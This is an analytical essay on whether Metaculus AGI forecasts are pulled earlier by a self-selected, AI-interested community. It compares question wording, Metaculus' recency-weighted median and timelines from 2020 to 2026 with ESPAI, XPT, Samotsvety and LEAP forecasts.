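# Are Metaculus AGI forecasts skewed by a self-selected community interested in AI?

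## What do the Metaculus AGI questions ask, and how have the answers moved?

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where volunteers estimate how likely future events are and when they will happen. Two of its best-known questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI system that can do all the kinds of mental work people do. The median date on the older question moved about 25 years earlier between 2020 and 2023, and Metaculus forecasters have usually given earlier dates than AI researchers give in surveys. Some readers think this is because people choose whether to forecast, and those keen on AI may do so more often. Others think the forecasters took in new evidence sooner than the researchers did. Judging between these explanations has to start with the wording of the two questions, because both cover something narrower, and in places odder, than AGI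 in the loose sense.

### How Metaculus turns many forecasts into one date

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of AI and other disruptive technologies. Anyone can open an account and forecast without having a background in AI or staking any money. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, people take part because of a mixture of accuracy leaderboards, tournament prizes, the wish to be right and enjoyment. By default, the site excludes bots from its published figures.

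On a question about a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates. The event is as likely to come before the median date as after it. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the probability, leaving a quarter before it and a quarter after it. In February 2025, the crowd's forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 4 April 2030 and an interquartile range from October 2026 to April 2038 for AGI as that question defines it. A wide range can mean that individual forecasters are unsure, or that they are confident but disagree with each other.

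The community prediction that Metaculus publishes is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from the oldest (*n* = 1) to the newest, and gives each a weight proportional to e^√*n*. This is meant to make the median follow shifts in opinion without moving much because of a few outliers. As a rule of thumb, on a question with *N* forecasters, about √*N* new or revised forecasts will change the median substantially.

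For a question with 1,800 forecasters, √*N* is about 42. Under the formula, the newest 42 forecasts carry about 40 percent of the total weight, and the newest 60 carry more than half. The weight depends only on when people last forecast, not on how accurate they have been. (Metaculus stopped using a second aggregate, which did weight users by their record, in November 2024.) A few dozen new forecasters can therefore move the date even if no earlier forecaster changes their mind. This possibility matters for April 2022, when many new people joined.

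Metaculus also limits stale forecasts by withdrawing them, by default, after 10 percent of the question's lifetime. This has almost no effect on the two AGI questions, because they opened in 2020 and close around the start of 2200, so 10 percent of their lifetime is about 18 years.

The questions' long lifetimes also mean that points give forecasters little reason to think hard about either question, though they may have other reasons to do so. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a logarithmic rule. On a date question, a forecaster's raw score is the natural logarithm of the probability density they placed on the correct date. The rule is "proper", meaning that people get the best score on average by reporting what they really believe. Metaculus then converts the result into a Baseline score, which compares the forecast with a flat distribution, and a Peer score, which compares it with everyone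 else's. Both are averages over the question's whole scheduled life, and every moment after an early resolution counts as zero. If the older AGI question resolved in September 2027, less than 8 of its 180 years would count towards the score, and forecasters would get roughly 4 percent of what equally good forecasts would score on a question that ran to its planned close.

Metaculus argues for crowd forecasts on the grounds that individual errors tend to cancel, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way." Giving recent forecasts more weight and using scoring rules cannot ensure that this condition holds.

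### What a system has to do

The older question, here called the Weak question, dates from January 2020, when a user listed as Anthony posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the wording as it stood in March 2023. A single software system must pass four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily complete:

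- It must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots. In a Turing test, judges converse with a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell them apart. To succeed, in the summary given by *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, the machine has to convince the judges that the human is the AI.
- It must score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, where people also score 90 percent or more. The items turn on ambiguous pronouns. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases to see what "it" refers to.
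- It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. The March 2023 wording allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which is awkward to certify for a model that has read much of the web.
- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

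The system must also be "unified", so four specialized programs bundled together would not count. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress during the game. Either a public demonstration or a confident and credible statement from the developers can settle the question. If people dispute the case, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The question then resolves to the date on which somebody first described the system publicly, which may already be in the past.

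*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. That seems right, since a developer can train a system for an exam or a video game, but a judge can change tactics halfway through a conversation.

The Strong question followed in August 2020. Its title drops the word "weakly", and its tests need only be within the reach of at least some humans. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* holds a copy of the page from March 2026. These are its tests:

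- The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. One demonstration is enough.
- It must average at least 90 percent on a large set of exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled from dozens of academic and professional subjects.
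- It must solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with its first answer to each.

Here too the system must be unified. The text Matuschak quotes gives the example of a system that reports its progress and identifies objects while it builds the model.

Both lists are in some ways much easier than "can do any human job". Neither requires a project that lasts months or a new scientific discovery. The longest tasks are assembling one model kit and playing up to 100 hours of a video game. A system could pass every test and still be useless as an employee if it lost track of a large task or could not learn from its mistakes over a year.

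In other ways the bar is higher than many people's idea of AGI. Many definitions cover only work that a person can do at a computer, and a system that did all of a company's office work could still fail the Strong question because it couldn't assemble the model Ferrari. If a definition's "any job" includes manual jobs, the Ferrari tests only a small sample of them. The Turing tests also require a machine to pass for a person, which few jobs do. A machine that replied instantly and knew too much would give itself away. Someone also has to build the robot and run the Turing tests, and a developer with a profitable product may see no reason to do either. Matuschak considers GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, already a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", and notes that even the Metaculus criteria for weak AGI are stricter than his own.

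### The medians from 2020 to 2026

Early readings of the Weak question are sparse. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a 2023 news report, gave a median of January 2026. It described this as about 25 years earlier than the prediction made in early 2020, which implies that the earlier prediction was near 2051. By July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,663 forecasters and a median of May 2027.

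**Weak question**

| Reading | Median | Interquartile range | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | – | about 31 |
| The Decoder, 2023 | January 2026 | – | 2 to 3 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – | 2.0 |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Dec 2025 to May 2030 | 1.8 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | 2.0 |
| Spring 2026 | April 2028 | – | about 2 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | Nov 2026 to Mar 2032 | 2.0 |
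| Metaculus, July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | Sept 2026 to Nov 2029 | 1.1 |

From the end of 2024 to June 2026, the median date moved a year and a half later, but the event stayed about two years away. This would happen if forecasters thought the event was equally likely every month and it kept not happening. With a constant rate *h* per year, the median lies ln 2 / *h* years ahead, so a median of two years implies *h* ≈ 0.35, or roughly a 29 percent chance in any given year. The real forecasts have a wider spread than this simple model, but it shows that the median can move later because time passes without a resolution and the near dates drop out of the curve, even if forecasters are no more pessimistic about AI progress.

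Forecasts on the Strong question moved differently. The figures below for 2020 to 2023 are rounded, and the February 2026 value comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

**Strong question**

| Reading | Median | Interquartile range | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2020 | about 2032 | – | about 12 |
| October 2021 | about 2047 | – | about 25 |
| April 2022 | about 2036 | – | about 14 |
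| October 2022 | about 2039 | – | about 17 |
| March 2023 | about 2033 | – | about 10 |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | Oct 2026 to Apr 2038 | 5.1 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | July 2032 | Nov 2027 to Dec 2041 | 6.9 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | June 2033 | Oct 2028 to June 2045 | 7.6 |
| Longterm Wiki, February 2026 | April 2033 | – | 7.1 |
| Longterm Wiki, March 2026 | September 2032 | – | 6.5 |
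| Metaculus, July 2026 | 8 November 2030 | – | 4.3 |

In the question's first year, the median moved later, from about 2032 to about 2047. It then moved 11 years earlier in six months, slightly later again, and then earlier until early 2025. During 2025 it moved more than three years later, far more than the passing of time can explain.

The medians alone also can't show that forecasters changed their minds, because a change of this size could come from new people, new opinions or both. Between February and August 2025, the number of people who had answered the Strong question rose from 1,499 to 1,741. If none of the earlier forecasters had revised their predictions in those months, the 242 newcomers would have held about 95 percent of the weight in the community prediction. Many earlier forecasters surely did revise, so the newcomers' share would have been smaller.

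By July 2026 both medians had moved earlier again, and both questions were still open.

### Did the median fall "from 50 years to 5"?

People who write about AI timelines often say that the Metaculus median for AGI has fallen from 50 years to 5 since 2020. The 5-year figure matches the Strong question in February 2025, when the median was 5.1 years away, but not the Weak question, whose median was already two years away in December 2024.

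The 50-year figure is harder to find. The Strong question did not exist before August 2020. Its forecast was about 12 years away that autumn, and its highest forecast in the table was about 25 years away. The Weak question's forecast was about 31 years away at the start of 2020. Even combining the start of the Weak question with the end of the Strong question, which would be a mistake because the tests are so different, would give a fall from 31 years to 5.

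The mean forecast might come closer to the claimed figure than the median does. These forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which raises the mean but not the median. In February 2025, the community gave a 1.7 percent chance to dates after 2199, which alone adds about three years to the mean. The mean in 2020 could therefore have been near 50 years, but a claim based on it should specify that it uses the mean.

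The forecast for the Weak question fell sharply, from about 31 years away in early 2020 to about one year away in July 2026. The Strong question's median date moved much less, from about 2032 in autumn 2020 to November 2030 in July 2026. That shortened the forecast wait from 12 years to 4, but most of the drop comes from the six years that passed between the two forecasts.

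## How much earlier are the Metaculus dates than those of AI researchers and other forecasters?

In January 2023, the research group Epoch AI published a review comparing the best-known AGI forecasts. It used the Metaculus Strong question as it stood on 11 October 2022, when the median of 314 people's forecasts was 2039. That was 20 years earlier than the 2059 date from the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which 738 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences had answered. Eight members of the forecasting team Samotsvety (2023) had a median of 2043, close to the Metaculus date.

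The near-term odds differed in the same way. Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 29 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and Samotsvety's forecasters gave it 28 percent, but the researchers gave it only 12 percent. For 2100, the odds were 83 percent from Metaculus, 89 percent from Samotsvety and 74 percent from the researchers, so in relative terms the groups disagreed more about whether AGI would arrive by 2030 than about whether it would arrive this century.

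Epoch AI also asked its staff how likely each source was to be well calibrated on this problem. (For a well-calibrated forecaster, things given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time.) After scaling and averaging the answers, it gave Samotsvety a weight of 0.40, Metaculus 0.23 and the ESPAI 0.08, with the rest going to two individual forecasters. Metaculus got almost three times the researchers' weight, but this reflects the staff's opinions and doesn't show that its date was better. Nobody could have measured how well any of the groups predicts the arrival of AGI, and the review itself calls Metaculus's accuracy on long-term AI questions unclear.

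Samotsvety's agreement with Metaculus is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus and adapted its definition of AGI from a Metaculus question. Under that definition, AGI arrives when a system can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who has better general knowledge than 95 percent of people and can consult experts. The eight forecasters' medians ran from 2034 to 2060. Samotsvety averaged them to get 2041, while the median of the eight is 2038, and Epoch got 2043 by fitting a curve to each forecast and combining the odds. The choice of method alone can change the date by five years, so a difference of a few years between groups means little.

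### How far wording moves the researchers' date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the ESPAI. The survey's best-known result is its forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to leave out tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, to consider what will be feasible rather than what people will adopt, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

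The 2016 survey, with 352 respondents, gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2061. AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the date dropped to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, 1,714 of whom answered the HLMI question. The questions stay almost identical from one survey to the next, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so new wording can't explain the drop. AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

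Across 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, the researchers' expected date moved only one year earlier on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI. Their views on when AI will be able to do "every task" seem much less stable than their views on specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song.

The 2023 survey also asked 774 of the respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than HLMI. This is odd, since a machine that can do every task in a job can presumably do the job. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. These respondents may have given later dates because they had just thought about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. They may also have pictured more physical work,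 or considered adoption despite being told not to.

The researchers' dates also depend on the format of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50 percent point was 17 years away (about 2040) for the first group and 34 years away (about 2057) for the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Metaculus forecasters draw a whole curve over dates, which doesn't exactly match either format. The nearest Metaculus reading in the previous section's table, about 2033 in March 2023, is 7 years earlier than the first group's date and 24 years earlier than the second's.

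The published date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Grace and colleagues average the probabilities for each year, whereas Metaculus takes a median. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data by pooling the task and occupation questions and taking medians, and got 2073. He has only moderate confidence in the pooling and very low confidence that medians are an improvement. He would rather people quote two points, a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

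His tables of raw answers allow a narrower check, using HLMI alone. Among respondents who filled in years, the median answer reached 50 percent at 20 years, rather than 17. Among those who filled in probabilities, it did so at 40 years, rather than 34. Treating the researchers' answers more as Metaculus treats its own would therefore widen the gap by a few years.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but at least one date moved later. In 2023 the researchers thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, or about 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a median of about 2054 for the 2024 survey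 and adds that AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026.

### Almost the same question, on the same day

The best comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. It included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes for good arguments.

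One XPT question was about when "advanced AI" would arrive. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The first three requirements are also in the Strong question, while the video game comes from the Weak question and replaces the Strong question's model Ferrari task. Hadshar rates the XPT criteria as easier than the Strong question's and harder than the Weak question's, so anyone who answered both the XPT and Strong questions should have given the XPT question an earlier date, or at least the same one.

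The superforecasters' median was 2060. On 31 October 2022, the day the XPT forecasts closed, the Metaculus median for the Strong question was 2040. The superforecasters' date was 20 years later even though their question set an easier group of tests, so neither the definition nor the date of the survey can explain the gap. The XPT forecasters also knew about the Metaculus forecasts, because one of the arguments for later dates in the teams' write-ups was that Metaculus is too optimistic about AI.

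The XPT's experts gave a median of 2046, which is six years later than Metaculus, while the 2022 ESPAI's median was 20 years later. The XPT group included specialists in nuclear and biological risk, but the nine AI experts who answered had the same median. The smaller gap suggests that much of the ESPAI gap comes from the harder definition of HLMI. However, nine people are too few to confirm this, and they were not a random sample of conference authors.

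The superforecasters' answers also varied greatly with the question. The 1 percent by 2030 that people sometimes compare with Metaculus's 29 percent comes from a different XPT question, which asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave 20.5 percent by 2050 and 74.8 percent by 2100 on that question. A straight line between those two points crosses 50 percent at about 2077, 17 years after their date for "advanced AI".

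After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or that changes the world as profoundly as such AI would. They gave AGI only a 13 percent chance of arriving by 2070. Most of them evidently thought a machine could pass the Turing test, the exams and the video game decades before it could replace human workers.

### What experts and superforecasters expected in 2026

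The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The system doesn't need a robot body, so it wouldn't have to assemble a model Ferrari as the Strong question requires. But the Strong question has no comparable requirement to outperform very good professionals, such as lawyers, accountants and architects, at nearly all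 their desk work.

The date also depends on a future vote. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the LEAP panelists agree that it exists, which could be some time after a system first meets the criteria.

The experts' median of 2050 assumes that the panel agrees on this before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. The Metaculus median has no such condition. Without it, the LEAP median would be the year by which the overall chance reaches 50 percent, which happens when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional forecast was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so interpolating gives about 2057. This figure is rough, because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other, but it is fairer to compare with the Metaculus median than 2050 is.

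### All the forecasts together

| Group | Forecast made | What has to happen | Sample | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers | 2016 | HLMI: machines better and cheaper at every task | 352 | 2061 |
| ESPAI researchers | 2022 | HLMI | 738 | 2059 or 2060 |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | Strong question: Turing test, exams, programming, model car | 314 | 2039 or 2040 |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | As the Strong question, but a video game instead of the model car | 32–34 | 2060 |
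| XPT experts, all fields | October 2022 | Same as XPT superforecasters | 23–24 | 2046 |
| XPT experts on AI | October 2022 | Same as XPT superforecasters | 9 | 2046 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Adversarial Turing test against a very knowledgeable person | 8 | 2041 (2043 in Epoch's version) |
| Metaculus | March 2023 | Strong question | – | about 2033 |
| ESPAI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 1,714 | 2047 |
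| ESPAI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 774 | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals at desk work, by panel vote | at least 264 with superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | see above | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Strong question | 1,741 in August 2025 | November 2030 |

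Differences in definition alone could produce the whole 20-year gap between Metaculus and the 2022 ESPAI. On 31 October 2022, the Metaculus medians for the Weak and Strong questions were 12 years apart, at 2028 and 2040. The XPT superforecasters' two dates were about 17 years apart, and the ESPAI researchers' two dates in 2023 were 69 years apart. HLMI covers every task that human workers do, while the Strong question covers only four tests, so a researcher who agreed with the Metaculus crowd about AI progress would still give HLMI a later date.

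Two of the differences should instead make the researchers' dates earlier. HLMI only has to be feasible, while the Strong question requires someone to build the system, test it and announce the result. Researchers taking the ESPAI are also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, while Metaculus forecasters have to allow for wars and other disasters. No one can say exactly how many of the 20 years come from the definition, but the six-year gap with the XPT's experts is the best clue available.

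The gap also depends on when the Metaculus median was taken, because it can move quickly. The researchers' date of 2047 is 8 years later than the Metaculus median from October 2022 but 14 years later than the one from March 2023. The March figure is the fairer comparison because the 2023 ESPAI took place in October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out.

The 20-year gap between the Metaculus date and that of the XPT superforecasters comes from differences in the forecasters and their methods, not from any of the factors above.

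### Has the gap narrowed since 2023?

The gap between the Metaculus median and the ESPAI researchers' HLMI date narrowed from about 20 years in 2022 to about 14 in 2023, because the researchers' date moved 13 years earlier while the Metaculus median moved about six.

The gap shows no sign of narrowing further in the 2026 forecasts. The LEAP experts' forecast of 2050 is about 19 years later than the Metaculus median as of July 2026, and without the condition that AGI arrives this century, the difference is about 27 years. The harder definition must account for some of that, and LEAP's experts are not the same people as the ESPAI's researchers. Still, the relative difference in expected waits has grown sharply. In 2022 the researchers expected to wait about twice as long as the Metaculus forecasters (37 years against 17). In 2026 the LEAP experts expected to wait more than five times as long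 (24 years against a little over 4).

The superforecasters have changed their position more than any other group. In 2022 their date was 14 years later than the experts', and in 2026 it was three years earlier. Their date moved from 2060 for a fairly easy set of tests to 2047 for a much harder one, although part of that shift comes from the condition attached to the LEAP date. Their median is now about 16 years later than Metaculus's, compared with 20 in 2022, but only the 2022 gap is between comparable forecasts.

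## Does the forecasters' interest in AI pull the dates earlier?

In October 2022, the XPT's superforecasters gave a date 20 years later than the Metaculus crowd's, even though their date was for an easier set of tests. One possible reason is that Metaculus forecasters choose for themselves which questions to answer, and that choice may depend on what they already believe.

Self-selection could pull the dates earlier because people who expect AGI within a decade or two have more reason to care about its date than people who expect it next century or never. They would therefore be more likely to find the question, answer it and come back to revise their answer. The median would then be earlier than in a random sample of equally well-informed people, even if everyone forecasts honestly and carefully. Metaculus's weighting could add to the effect, because recent forecasts count for more and keen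 people probably revise more often.

The size of the effect depends on how much people disagree and how strongly their views affect whether they answer. Suppose equally informed people give dates spread evenly from 2030 to 2070, with a median of 2050, and those who expect AGI before 2050 are twice as likely to answer. Two-thirds of the answers then fall before 2050, and the median moves to 2045. If they are ten times as likely to answer, it moves to 2041. If the dates are spread over 80 years instead, a twofold difference in the likelihood of answering moves the median 10 years earlier rather than 5. In this simple model, a 20-year shift requires both very wide disagreement and very strong selection.

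### Who are the forecasters?

Benjamin Todd made the argument briefly in 2025, writing that Metaculus forecasters seem to be "unusually into AI". He thought Samotsvety's forecasters were also selected for their interest in AI, but he gave no figures for either group.

There may be no figures on the makeup of Metaculus's forecasters. In *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, Orr (2025) studied how Metaculus users predicted the peak of a COVID-19 wave. The site had about 15,000 forecasters and collected no demographic data on them. Orr also could not get a summary of the participants' past performance.

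Researchers know a little more about superforecasters. According to older figures quoted in *ForecastBench* (2024), 83 percent were men, 74 percent were US citizens and their average age was 40. Similar figures for Metaculus would not show how interested its forecasters are in AI. It would be more useful to know how much each person had thought about AGI before joining, and how many of their forecasts are on other subjects.

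Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), that many of the AI forecasters on Metaculus read LessWrong, a forum where the dangers of advanced AI are a main subject. Alexander belongs to that community and is well placed to notice, but he gave no count. It is plausible that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, but this rests on people's impressions.

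### What older predictions suggest

Some figures are available for a different group, people who published predictions about human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, collected these predictions, and AI Impacts sorted the people who made them by field. The medians below, from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, cover predictions made since 2000.

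| Group | Statements | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

The AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier than the other AI researchers'. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, adds that about 85 percent of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. The data are rough because a colleague of Grace's sorted people into fields mostly from his own knowledge and some web searches, and because the predictions span at least 12 years.

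AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* offers the explanation that people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to enter it. It treats the gap of roughly two decades between the two groups of researchers as a probable upper limit on this bias, because other causes, such as wishful thinking about one's own project, would also make AGI researchers' dates too early. AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain the difference instead, since people working on AGI may see progress before others do.

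The limit is not firm. If the AGI researchers' extra knowledge gave them reasons to expect *later* dates, it would partly offset the effect of selection, which would then be stronger than the gap suggests. The limit also applies only to the difference between two groups of AI researchers, all of whom chose to work on AI. AI Impacts allows for a bias of several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else, but its sample of other people has only six members. A separate survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found little difference between computer scientists and other academics.

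Grace tried to tell the explanations apart by looking at how the dates were distributed. If AGI researchers were overconfident about their own projects, they might shorten every waiting time by the same fraction. Selection would make their dates look like the early part of the other researchers' range, while expertise might produce a narrower band or rule out some dates. All three patterns roughly fitted the data, so Grace could not tell which explanation was right.

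Forecasting on Metaculus is more like choosing to publish a prediction than choosing a career. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people who expect AI soon have more reason to speak up, because their view is more surprising and more worrying. Someone writing a book about 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, but may leave it out if they expect it in 2090. In a rough comparison, AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates up to two decades later than voluntary statements by similar people. It estimates that this bias moves the median published prediction earlier by less than a decade.

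Metaculus falls between a survey and a set of published statements. People see the question before deciding whether to answer, so their views can affect that decision, as with a published prediction. But a forecast takes minutes, and someone who expects AGI in 2090 can enter that date as easily as 2030. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) reports that Metaculus users also forecast at their leisure and can see the crowd's median, which may draw newcomers' answers towards it. This suggests a smaller bias than the two-decade gap between the groups of researchers, but applying any of these figures to Metaculus is an inference.

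### New forecasters in April 2022

In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (12 April 2022), Leong pointed out that the Weak question's median had moved six years earlier, to 2036. Leong thought recent AI papers were the cause. In the comments, Basil Halperin asked whether existing forecasters had changed their dates or new people with earlier dates had joined. He noted that the number of forecasters had risen 25 percent in a month, from 284 to 354. Another commenter counted about 60 newcomers in the previous few days and suspected that hype had brought them in.

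By 18 April the same median had fallen to 2033, after about a year in the 2040s. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, Alexander listed three advances that came just before the fall: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and the Chinchilla paper, which showed how to train better models with the same computing power. He doubted that these were bigger steps than earlier ones, yet the forecast wait had halved from about 20 years to 10. He named another possible cause, a LessWrong post from earlier that month by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk who expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. The post contained little new information about dates, but it alarmed many readers. Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt each other's views without adding evidence, but he did not know whether that had moved the forecasts.

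Newcomers can pull the median earlier even if nobody changes their mind. As an invented example, suppose 284 forecasters have dates spread evenly from 2028 to 2056, so their median is 2042. If 70 people then join, all with dates before 2036, the middle of the 354 forecasts moves to about 2038.5, three and a half years earlier. For an ordinary median to reach 2036, about 122 such newcomers would have to join.

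But Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight when it calculates its median. Under its formula, the 70 newcomers would hold about 87 percent of the total weight if none of the 284 earlier forecasters had revised their forecasts. The published median would then fall among the newcomers' dates. If those dates were spread evenly from 2028 to 2036, the median would be about 2032, ten years earlier than before. Newcomers could therefore have caused the entire six-year fall in the actual median, although any revisions by earlier forecasters would have reduced the newcomers' weight.

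Even a fall in the median caused entirely by newcomers could be informative. If the new papers persuaded people that AGI was closer, and those people then signed up to say so, the median moved because of evidence. Halperin thought both kinds of change were informative, but he worried that on a forecasting site, a change caused by newcomers might reflect only a shift in who was forecasting.

An analyst could answer much of his question using each person's history of forecasts. The analyst could take the 284 people who had forecast by March and recalculate the median for mid-April using only their latest dates. If it was still near 2042, the newcomers caused the fall, and if it was near 2036, the earlier forecasters had moved their dates earlier too. Some people may have changed their minds without logging in, so the analyst should also look separately at those who made a new forecast in April.

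The next step would be to compare the newcomers' first dates with the dates that existing forecasters gave in the same week. Similar dates would suggest that both groups were responding to the same news. Much earlier dates from the newcomers would point to selection, although the newcomers might also know more. The forecast histories could also show whether people who forecast on many subjects give later AGI dates than people who forecast only on AI. Nobody appears to have published such a breakdown for either question.

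### Are the other groups any more neutral?

If interest in AI pulls the dates earlier, Metaculus forecasters should give earlier dates than equally informed people with no special interest in AI. Such people are hard to find, because people usually learn about a subject out of interest. Someone who checks an AGI forecast every month has probably read more about new AI models than someone who never checks one.

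The same difficulty arises in the 2023 ESPAI. Among respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71 percent gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought about them little. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking more presumably improves predictions, but that people may also think more because they are already worried. These answers are about outcomes, but early AGI dates could likewise reflect either more thought or the worry that prompted it. The XPT's AI specialists did not give earlier dates than its other experts, though there were only nine of them.

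Superforecasters may have the opposite bias. On many of the short-range questions on which they earned the title, the safest forecast is that little will change. Choosing people with the best records could therefore favor those who are slow to expect change, which would be a weakness when forecasting a new technology. Hadshar notes that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than experts, but that evidence that their skill extends to technology is limited. The 20-year gap in 2022 could come from their caution as well as from enthusiasm on Metaculus.

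AI researchers also choose whether to answer surveys. Of those invited, 17 percent took the ESPAI in 2022 and 15 percent did in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that the earlier surveys had too few respondents to represent the field. The organizers tried to limit this problem by offering $50 in 2023 and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

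Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. They concluded that most groups responded at similar rates. However, people working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69 percent of the average rate.

Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84 percent of the average rate, and this difference matters most for dates because they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They made up about 39 percent of those who gave a region and an HLMI forecast, and correcting for their lower response rate would raise that to about 46 percent. A rough calculation suggests that this would move the survey's date earlier by less than a year, slightly narrowing the gap with Metaculus.

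A match on region and career still doesn't rule out a difference in opinion. AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond. But only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so people with a strong interest in that question can't make up most of the sample.

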